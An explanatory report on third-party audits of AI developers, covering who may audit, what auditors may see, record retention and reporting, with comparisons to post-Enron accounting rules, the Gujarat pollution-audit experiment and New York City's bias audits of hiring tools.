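# Third-party auditing of AI systems: auditor qualifications, access rights, record retention and reporting

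## What an outside AI audit is and the questions its rules must answer

In a third-party AI audit, a body outside the company that builds an AI system examines the system or the company itself. The auditor compares its findings with stated criteria (a law, a technical standard or the company's own published promises) and writes a conclusion that others can rely on. Accountants, aircraft inspectors and food-testing laboratories have worked in a similar way for decades, but the practice is new in AI. A 2026 Illinois law requires audits of large developers, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

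### Why publication does not settle the matter

Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their developers largely assess these models themselves, testing them before release and publishing the results in a model report, or system card. The Federation of American Scientists observed in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors they select. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, similarly said in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that internal teams assess what a model can do and whether the safeguards suffice, and that outsiders complement them where appropriate.

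A company that tests its own AI systems gains from a favourable result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a private auditing profession under public oversight, describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule. It argues that publishing more information cannot solve this on its own, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret.

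Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, measured how much a reader can learn from what developers publish. They scored the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a checklist of what an outsider needs to know to judge such a test. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, but seven of the 23 criteria went unmet in all three. For instance, none gave a sample question or stated concretely what result would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

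Small choices of method can greatly affect an evaluation's results. OpenAI gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models on a harder form in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder form only after OpenAI's report had come out, so nothing here suggests concealment. But a reader who saw only the report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

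Developers could close some of these gaps by publishing more, as Reed and colleagues urge, but others will remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the obstacles in biology: information that may be harmful to share, national security laws and weapons treaties that researchers might break by running or publishing a study, and data that governments have classified. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes private evaluations of workflows that map directly onto harmful biological agents, which it would be reckless to publish. Someone outside the company has to examine such evidence in private and tell everyone else what they may conclude from it. Under STREAM, a developer that withholds a detail as too sensitive can still meet the criterion if a third party attests to it.

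### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

Developers sometimes say they tested a model for bioweapons assistance before release and found no meaningful risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, drew on knowledge tests, agentic tasks, refusal tests and a trial with human participants, and concluded that the model's contribution to biological-weapons capability was immaterial compared with openly downloadable models. An outsider could respond to such a statement in four ways.

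An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator might ask the model laboratory troubleshooting questions, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. An evaluation produces a measurement, but it does not show whether the developer ran its own test when and how it claims.

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. Here the verifier would want dated logs showing that the test came before the release, and proof that the developer tested the same model it released. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) includes a reporting template for developers to state whether the tested version was identical to the released one and which safeguards were active during the test.

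An audit is broader than an evaluation or a verification, both of which supply evidence for it. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. The auditor of the bioweapons claim would also use interviews and internal documents, weigh all the evidence against criteria fixed beforehand, and write a conclusion with reasons.

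Certification is a formal statement that a model or company meets a set of requirements. A hospital or government buyer can rely on the certificate without repeating the assessment. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes proposals for independent verification organizations, outside assessors that would certify models. A certificate can quickly become outdated because developers frequently change their models and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each certificate specify the model version and safety configuration it is based on, and that it expire or be reviewed again when these change materially.

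Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, and warned that this leaves them with mismatched expectations of the same exercise. Researchers also disagree about whether to combine two kinds of work. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, separates generating new facts about a model from analysing existing evidence, and finds it odd that proposals such as *Frontier AI Auditing* combine them. He thinks the two plausibly require very different skills, and that a security tester gains little from working in the same organisation as the people who make the overall assessment. Brundage and colleagues would let one lead auditor coordinate specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, though on either view a good test score alone does not amount to an audit.

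### Compliance and adequacy

An audit also needs a standard to judge against, and the choice of standard affects how much assurance a favourable conclusion gives. Suppose the developer has a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. In it, the developer promises to run a virology test before every release and to add safeguards whenever a new model outperforms the previous one.

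A compliance audit checks whether the company did what a law or its own policy requires. The auditor would check that the company ran the test on time and on the right version, that the result reached the person with authority to stop the release, and that the company put the safeguards in place if the score required them. An adequacy assessment examines whether the policy and the safeguards are good enough to control the risk. The assessor would question the test itself, the level that triggers action, and how well the safeguards withstand attack. If its models scored like o3 and o1, this developer could pass the compliance audit because the two tie at 59%. The adequacy assessor would object that a harder form of the same test shows a clear rise from one model to the next.

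Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* and cover only compliance. They prefer "review" when the company has adopted the standard voluntarily, and use "audit" for legal duties and for more formal procedures that give a higher level of assurance. The task is much the same under either name, so this report uses "compliance audit" for both.

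Compliance is easier to audit because the text already exists. But when a company writes that text itself, it can make the audit easy by promising little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer whose only claim is that it thought about safety before deployment. An auditor could confirm this without the public learning anything useful, so they want auditors to apply outside standards and industry best practice as well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks published by leading developers sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits. An auditor cannot establish that a company exceeded its own limits if its framework doesn't define them.

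### The parties to an audit

The audited company holds nearly all the evidence. The auditor may be an accounting firm, a law firm, a security company, a specialist evaluation group such as METR, or several of these together; Homewood and colleagues consider all of them as candidates. The audited company often pays for the audit itself. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations, which puts them at risk of depending financially on the companies whose products they evaluate.

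When a law requires the audit, a regulator is also involved and may set the criteria, approve the auditors, receive the reports and punish violations. Some proposals go further and would have a government body assess AI systems and approve them before release. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to match the industry's pace, and that unsupervised private auditors would gradually come to provide only the appearance of compliance.

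The last group to consider is the report's readers. Customers, insurers, investors and the public all need to know whether the developer's claim is true. Board members, senior managers and employees on other projects need to know too, because, as Homewood and colleagues note, they often cannot see whether the safety team follows the framework. Rival developers are also readers, since some companies define acceptable risk by what their competitors have already released. These readers want different things from a report, and few of them have a say in the audit's design. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that a poorly constructed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

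### Internal auditors, contracted auditors and uninvited researchers

Internal audit dates to the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says that internal audit examines a company's governance, risk management and controls. It reports directly to the board, which gives it some distance from the managers whose work it checks, and in principle it has unrestricted access to internal information. A company can use its own staff, outsource the function entirely, or place outside specialists under an in-house chief audit executive. The paper sees advantages in the last arrangement because the company can set a different level of access to sensitive material for each person. Hiring outsiders does not by itself make the work a third-party audit, because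 its purpose is still to inform the board.

Audits of an AI developer can cover three layers. Model-level audits test for dangerous capabilities and check what the model refuses to do. They give the most direct view of the risk, but their findings go out of date quickly as users discover new ways around the safeguards. System-level audits examine access controls, monitoring and the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Governance-level audits examine who may approve or halt a release, and their findings stay current longest because these arrangements seldom change. For the bioweapons claim, a model-level audit would cover the test and a governance-level audit would cover the decision that followed it.

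Evidence that AI companies have such a function is patchy. Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about their risk management. The White House accord of September 2026 also paired independent audits with "robust internal controls", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compared company frameworks, found at least two that did not mention internal or external audit, and three companies that had no public framework. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that assurance of any kind yet extended to company-wide governance. Brundage and colleagues add that internal audit alone is too close to the company to give outsiders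 credible assurance.

Companies hire contracted outside auditors by choice or because a law requires it. These auditors can see confidential material within the limits of their contracts. Developers usually negotiate the contracts privately and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. So far the access has mostly been shallow. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, although company chief executives have recently committed to hosting assessors with employee-like access.

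Uninvited researchers test the public product without a contract, often against the company's wishes, and publish what they find. In *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations*, the US telecommunications agency NTIA places them at the adversarial end of a range that runs to cooperative audits with substantial access. Bogen rates such work highest for independence, because the company controls neither the questions nor the wording of the findings. In the bioweapons case, an uninvited researcher may show that the released model answers a dangerous question, but she has no way to learn whether the developer ran its test or what it knew on the day of release.

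Access and independence tend to conflict. Much of the rule-making on third-party audits is meant to give outside auditors nearly as much access as insiders have while keeping them independent.

### Four questions for any set of audit rules

**Who may audit?** The auditor must be competent and independent. Auditing the bioweapons claim requires expertise in both language model testing and virology, and a single organisation may not have both. Independence depends on the auditor's fees, shareholdings, past employment and hopes of future work. If a company can shop around for a friendly auditor, deep access and thorough records only make that auditor's report more persuasive.

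**What may they see?** Access to the model ranges from black-box, where the auditor can only query it, to white-box, where she can also inspect internals such as the weights. For the bioweapons claim, she would also want a version with the safeguards removed, because refusals reveal little about what information the model could provide. Homewood and colleagues add the company's policies, internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems. Companies have reason to hesitate, because access can be misused. Homewood and colleagues cite a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data.

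A scope limitation is anything that keeps the auditor from examining what her conclusion depends on, and people disagree about how to treat one. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. Buck objects that if assessors assume the worst, outsiders can no longer accept their ratings as stated, and the company can discredit them more easily. But if assessors make their best guess instead, a company with damaging information benefits from hiding it. Either way, even the most independent expert can vouch only for what she saw, so a company that controls what she sees can largely control the result.

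**What must be kept, by whom and for how long?** The auditor keeps work papers that record her evidence, tests and reasoning. The company keeps the logs, the record of who approved the release and, ideally, a copy of the model version that it tested. Without these records, nobody can later tell a careful audit from a careless one, even if the auditor was well qualified and saw a great deal. Brundage and colleagues want documentation full enough for another auditor or an oversight body to reproduce the approach and check the results. The retention period matters because a dispute may easily outlast the model. Major models have appeared roughly every 110 days, by a count that Gomez and colleagues cite. In biology, storing the records also carries a risk, because the test questions and answer keys may be hazardous to release.

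**What must be reported, to whom and with what redactions?** Homewood and colleagues set out a range from no disclosure, through a bare acknowledgement that a review took place, to a detailed report with follow-up actions. Brundage and colleagues would require the report to state its scope and exclusions, the conclusions, the reasoning and the degree of confidence, for which they propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full text, while the public would receive a summary or a redacted version. Redacting sensitive passages is hard to avoid when the subject is bioweapons, but it leaves the public with conclusions that rest on facts it cannot see. Buck calls this practice "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. If the company alone decides what to remove, it can cut an unwelcome finding along with the hazardous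 details, and the public will have little way to tell a good audit from a poor one.

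## Audits of company accounts and factory pollution

People who draft rules for AI audits most often borrow from the auditing of company accounts. The United States rewrote its rules for those audits in 2002 after a scandal. The rules now cover who may audit, what auditors do when a client refuses access, and what records auditors must keep and what they must report, but companies still pay their own auditors. The other common reference is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which tested what happens when pollution auditors are not paid by the companies they audit.

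### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. In October 2001 it reported a large quarterly loss and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved the accounts year after year.

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron because it was so risky a client. They noted that its fees might one day reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to Enron's treatment of some of the partnerships, and the firm took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. Enron didn't need to offer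 a bribe to have influence over its auditor, because it chose the firm, paid it and could replace it. This is known as the "client pays" problem.

Andersen's handling of its own files did even more damage to the firm. In October 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, began asking Enron questions. Andersen managers then reminded the team auditing Enron to follow the firm's document policy, which called for discarding drafts and other material not needed in the final file. Staff shredded paper and deleted emails for more than two weeks, and stopped after the SEC served a subpoena in November. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict in 2005, long after Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. The Court ruled that the judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without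 finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Before Enron, the large audit firms reviewed each other's work, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review around the time Enron collapsed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that works under the SEC and is funded by a levy on public companies and brokers.

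To audit company accounts, an individual accountant now needs a licence from a state board, which sets the examination, education and experience required and can withdraw the licence for misconduct. A firm that audits public companies must also register with the PCAOB, which inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the others at least once every three years. The PCAOB also investigates firms and can fine them or end their registration. Federal and New York proposals to license AI auditors would similarly control who may audit AI systems.

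The Act also bars a firm from selling certain services to a company whose accounts it audits, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, outsourced internal audit and legal services. The firm may still do tax work if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves it in advance. This committee now appoints the auditor and sets its pay, instead of management. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand over their roles after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

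Audit firms must rotate the lead partner on a company's audit, but the company does not have to change firms. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. A new lead partner therefore still works for a firm that has an interest in keeping the client.

### When the client refuses access

An auditor who can't get the evidence she needs follows a set procedure. She asks management to lift the restriction, reports any refusal to the audit committee, and looks for other evidence of the same facts, such as by writing directly to the client's bank. If she still lacks the evidence, her published opinion has to reflect that. In a qualified opinion, she accepts the accounts except for the part she could not examine. In a disclaimer, she declines to give an opinion. An adverse opinion means that she has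 the evidence and it shows the accounts are materially wrong. Under PCAOB standards, auditors should ordinarily disclaim when the client imposed a significant restriction. Managers who refuse to confirm in writing what they have told the auditor also cannot receive a clean opinion.

The auditor can also resign. The company must then announce her departure within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with her, including any over the scope of the audit. It must also file a letter from her stating whether she agrees with the company's statements.

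When a company withholds evidence, a financial auditor withholds her opinion on the accounts. This offers a third option in the dispute about whether AI assessors should assume the worst or make their best guess when a developer withholds evidence. Withholding the opinion hurts a public company because the SEC does not accept accounts with a disclaimer of opinion, or with an opinion qualified because the audit's scope was limited, so the company falls behind on its legal filings. A developer that hired an auditor voluntarily would lose much less.

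### Work papers

After the Arthur Andersen scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made it a crime for auditors to willfully fail to keep their audit records. The Act set a minimum retention period of five years, and the SEC's rule extends it to seven years after the audit ends. The audit firm must keep its work papers, along with memos, letters and emails that contain conclusions, analyses or financial data connected with the audit, including those that contradict its final conclusion.

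PCAOB standards require audit records detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and how it reached its conclusions. The firm originally had 45 days after releasing its report to assemble the final file, and in 2024 the board voted to cut this to 14. After the deadline, the firm may add documents if it records the date, who prepared them and why they were added, but it may not remove any.

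An auditor who knowingly and wilfully breaks the retention rule faces up to ten years in prison. Anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one they only anticipate, faces up to twenty years. Andersen's staff could argue that they were following a routine policy for discarding documents. The retention rule largely removes that argument, because such a policy can no longer authorise the destruction of audit evidence.

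### What the PCAOB's inspections find

PCAOB inspectors examine parts of selected audits. Their most serious finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the firm signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence to support it. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) reports that inspectors looked at 780 public-company audits by 143 firms in 2025 and found such deficiencies in 23%, down from 38% in 2024. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) put the rate at 46% for 2023.

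| Type of audit firm | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms (Big Four, BDO, Grant Thornton) | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

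Fault rates vary widely even among the largest firms. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives 5% for Deloitte and for EY but 34% for BDO. Auditors of brokerage firms, whom the PCAOB inspects under a separate programme, do far worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found fault with 66% of the audits they picked in 2025.

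An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are correct. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 (apparently those of the six largest firms) led the company to correct its accounts. Inspectors also choose most audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate does not describe audits in general. Both points are fair, although the profession has an interest in stressing them. But a company corrects only the errors that somebody finds, so the low number of corrections is less reassuring than it sounds.

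It is also unclear whether the auditors improved or the inspectors became more lenient. George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, raised this question in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He estimated a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explains the Big Four's fall from 20% to 8%, and calculated that the trend of earlier years would have led to 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms can confidentially contest draft findings before the board. The four reports had all carried the same date the year before, but in 2026 their dates were spread across nine weeks. Kramer suspects that the board removed some findings, but he calls any such explanation speculative.

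The figures published since then only partly fit his suspicion. The deficiency rate fell most among annually inspected firms outside the big networks, from 52% to 18%, so favours to the largest firms can't be the whole explanation. General leniency might be, but it doesn't easily explain why the networks' non-US members did slightly worse. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reported that regulators elsewhere also recorded a small rise in findings in 2025. PCAOB enforcement did slow. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before the chair left in July and five under her acting successor. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October 2026 that staff were still working out why results had improved. He also wants inspectors to use the firms' own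 internal assessments to choose what to inspect, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Any deficiency rate depends on how strict the inspector is as well as how good the audits are, and outsiders can't separate the two without seeing the files.

### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers could check pollution audits by measuring emissions from the same chimney again. In Gujarat, the state's High Court had required high-risk plants since 1996 to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test, run with the state's pollution regulator, of a different way of organising these audits.

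The old system already had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI bill. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running, which is stricter than the American rule on audit partners, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer account of the project, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back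 or left the business because they could not do accurate work at a profit.

The sample was all 473 plants subject to private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old rules and placed 233, chosen at random, under a new scheme with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
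- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and dividing by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, which put all pollutants on one scale. They averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the back-checkers agreed on average. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to control plants without warning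 the auditors.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and auditors often reported numbers just below it. For particulates (soot and dust in chimney gas), 73% of control-group readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, whereas back-checks put only 19% in that range. The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones.

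Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, emissions from the treated plants were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the control group, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the difference. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut. The researchers presume that plants cleaned up because the regulator, which kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, would now see accurate readings.

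In a parallel trial, government inspectors visited some plants more than twice as often as usual. In the researchers' preliminary results, these plants received more citations and threats of closure, but there was no significant increase in costly penalties or reduction in pollution. The estimated effect on pollution was about half that of the audit reform, so the extra inspections may have had a real effect that was too small for the trial to detect.

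Gujarat adopted much of the scheme. Software introduced in 2015 assigns auditors at random. 3ie, which funded the evaluation, reports that the revised rules also include fixed fees and rechecks by academic experts.

### Why the experiment cannot show which part worked

The treated plants got all four parts together, so comparing them with the control group shows only the combined effect. Random assignment alone might have been enough to improve reporting, since a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. The back-checks might have made auditors fear exposure, or the higher fee might have given them more to lose. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that accuracy pay helped, because reporting improved when it began in the second year, but that evidence is not experimental. To separate the effects of all four parts fully, they would have needed sixteen groups, one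 for each combination, with about 30 plants in each.

The researchers also have reasons to think that the parts of the Gujarat scheme depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Back-checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient will still get work. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover an honest audit. If that is right, lawmakers who copied only the central pool from Gujarat could not expect false reports to fall by anything like 80%.

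### How far the analogy holds

Financial and pollution audits mostly check quantities that a second auditor can measure again. Financial auditors compare invoices and bank balances with written accounting rules, and pollution auditors compare laboratory results with a legal limit. AI safety has few settled criteria or measurable quantities. A second auditor could rerun a developer's virology test and confirm the score, but no agreed rule determines whether the developer should have used that test or a harder version. Nobody can measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so nobody can base an auditor's pay on how accurately they estimate it.

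This limits what AI regulators can take from Gujarat. Random assignment and a central pool would be easy to copy, but the researchers expected these parts to be weak without back-checks. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, and 42 audit firms worked there in the first year. With a handful of frontier developers and few qualified auditors, a lottery would often send the same auditors back to the same companies.

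The contrast with accounting is limited, however, because accountants also judge forecasts, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad. Numerical criteria don't guarantee a sound audit either. Enron could keep its Chewco partnership off its books only if outsiders had put in at least 3% of the capital. They had not, and Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld the side agreement that would have revealed the shortfall. A compliance audit of an AI developer can also rest on facts of this kind, such as the date of a test, but an adequacy assessment has far fewer of them to rely on.

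Supporters of AI audits can also reply that accounting did not begin with settled criteria. US law required public companies to publish audited accounts from the 1930s, but the profession only began issuing formal accounting rules in 1939. In 1938, investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in reported assets. Its auditors had neither checked the stock in the warehouses nor written to the customers who supposedly owed it money, because ordinary practice did not require either. The profession soon made both checks standard. On this view, auditors of AI systems should start work now and improve their standards as failures come to light, perhaps beginning with the accountants' general assurance standards.

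The history supports starting AI audits early, but accountants had two advantages. They could already count money when they began, and false accounts tend to be exposed when the company runs out of cash. An AI safeguard can be inadequate for years without anyone testing it, so a year without incidents is very little evidence that the previous year's favourable report was right. AI auditors would have to learn largely from smaller incidents and near misses, so developers would need to record these and keep the records.

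## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The auditor has to calculate how often the tool favours applicants of each sex and race. A second auditor could repeat that calculation, which makes these audits easier than audits of AI safety, where few quantities can be measured. But few employers have published an audit, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the others were required to.

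### Which hiring tools the law covers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines which tools the law covers. A covered tool uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output for each candidate, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview. A computer must have at least partly determined the tool's inputs and their relative weights. The law therefore does not cover a formula that a manager wrote by hand or software that only transcribes interviews.

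The law also applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. An employer that gives a test score and an interview equal weight doesn't need an audit, but it would need one if it gave the score slightly more weight.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people who work under the law. They attribute this narrow definition to industry lobbying, and they found that most companies considered their tools exempt.

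The law imposes duties on employers and employment agencies but not on the vendors that build most of the tools, largely because few of those vendors are likely to be based in the city. Each violation carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per day, but the law does not specify whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts as a separate violation.

### Who may carry out the audit

DCWP's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on the matters in the audit. They exclude anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the vendor or for an employer that uses the tool, or has a significant financial interest in either.

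These conditions are looser than the ones Congress imposed on financial auditors after Enron. The employer can choose its auditor and keep the same one indefinitely. A former employee of the vendor can serve as auditor a week after leaving, provided she was not involved with the tool.

The rules do not require auditors to prove their competence with a degree, examination or any other qualification. Auditors also need no licence or registration, so no authority can strike them off for poor work. In a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* during the consultation, a member of the public warned that auditing firms have economic interests of their own and might favour large clients. He wanted the city to regulate them as other industries regulate their auditors. The final rules did not include such regulation, and the accreditation of AI auditors remains in dispute.

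### The impact ratio

The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women for interviews, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor must also compare racial and ethnic groups this way, and combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women and white men.

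US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no such pass mark. It lets an employer keep using a tool with a poor result, without fixing it, as long as the employer publishes the result, although federal and state discrimination law still applies. DCWP's rules give the example of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, both below 0.8, and the rules present the audit as properly conducted.

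The ratio also leaves out a good deal:

- **Chance.** If the tool had selected two more women, the ratio would have been 0.81. With so few applicants, a tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.
- **Job performance.** The ratio does not show whether the tool picks people who do the job well, or whether the groups differed in their qualifications.
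- **Other kinds of discrimination.** The audit does not cover age or disability.
- **The alternative.** Employers don't have to publish the same figures for human recruiters, so an applicant can't tell whether the tool is more or less biased than a person would be.

For tools that score candidates without selecting anyone, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1.00, even if men hold the ten highest scores and the employer interviews only those ten. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the published audits for relying on measures that do not reflect how employers use the tools.

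Another gap is that the auditor reports how many applicants did not state their sex or race but leaves them out of the ratios. Suppose 20 more women had applied in the example without stating their sex. The true ratio would be 0.60 if the tool had selected none of them and 1.00 if it had selected 16. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported results consistent with the four-fifths rule, but that counting the omitted applicants could often have put the tool in breach of it.

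### The data and who controls it

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's use on real candidates. These records may come from several employers. An employer can rely on an audit of pooled records if it contributed its own or has never used the tool.

Pooling gives small employers enough data for a meaningful calculation, but it can hide a bad result. If the employer in the example added its 180 applicants to a pool of 10,000 men and 10,000 women in which the tool had selected 40% of each group, the pooled ratio would round to 1.00. The employer could publish that figure even though its own ratio was 0.75.

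If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The published summary must then explain why, and how the auditor obtained or generated the data. DCWP says, for example, that an employer with three years of adequate records may not use test data. But the rules never define "statistically significant", so the auditor must decide how much data is enough. Gerchick and colleagues list problematic uses of test data among the main weaknesses of the audits they read.

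The law gives the auditor no right of access to the tool or the records. In one of DCWP's examples, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor sends the auditor data it has collected from several employers. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), note that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The audit may also omit some historical data, such as a particular period, if the summary discloses the omission. An auditor who receives only a table of results can check the arithmetic but not whether the records are complete.

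### What employers must publish, and for how long

Before using a tool, the employer must post in the employment section of its website the date of the latest audit, a summary of its results, and the date it began using the tool. The summary must explain the source of the data and give the number of applicants, the rates and the impact ratios for each group. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the group's size and rate. The employer does not have to publish the auditor's full report.

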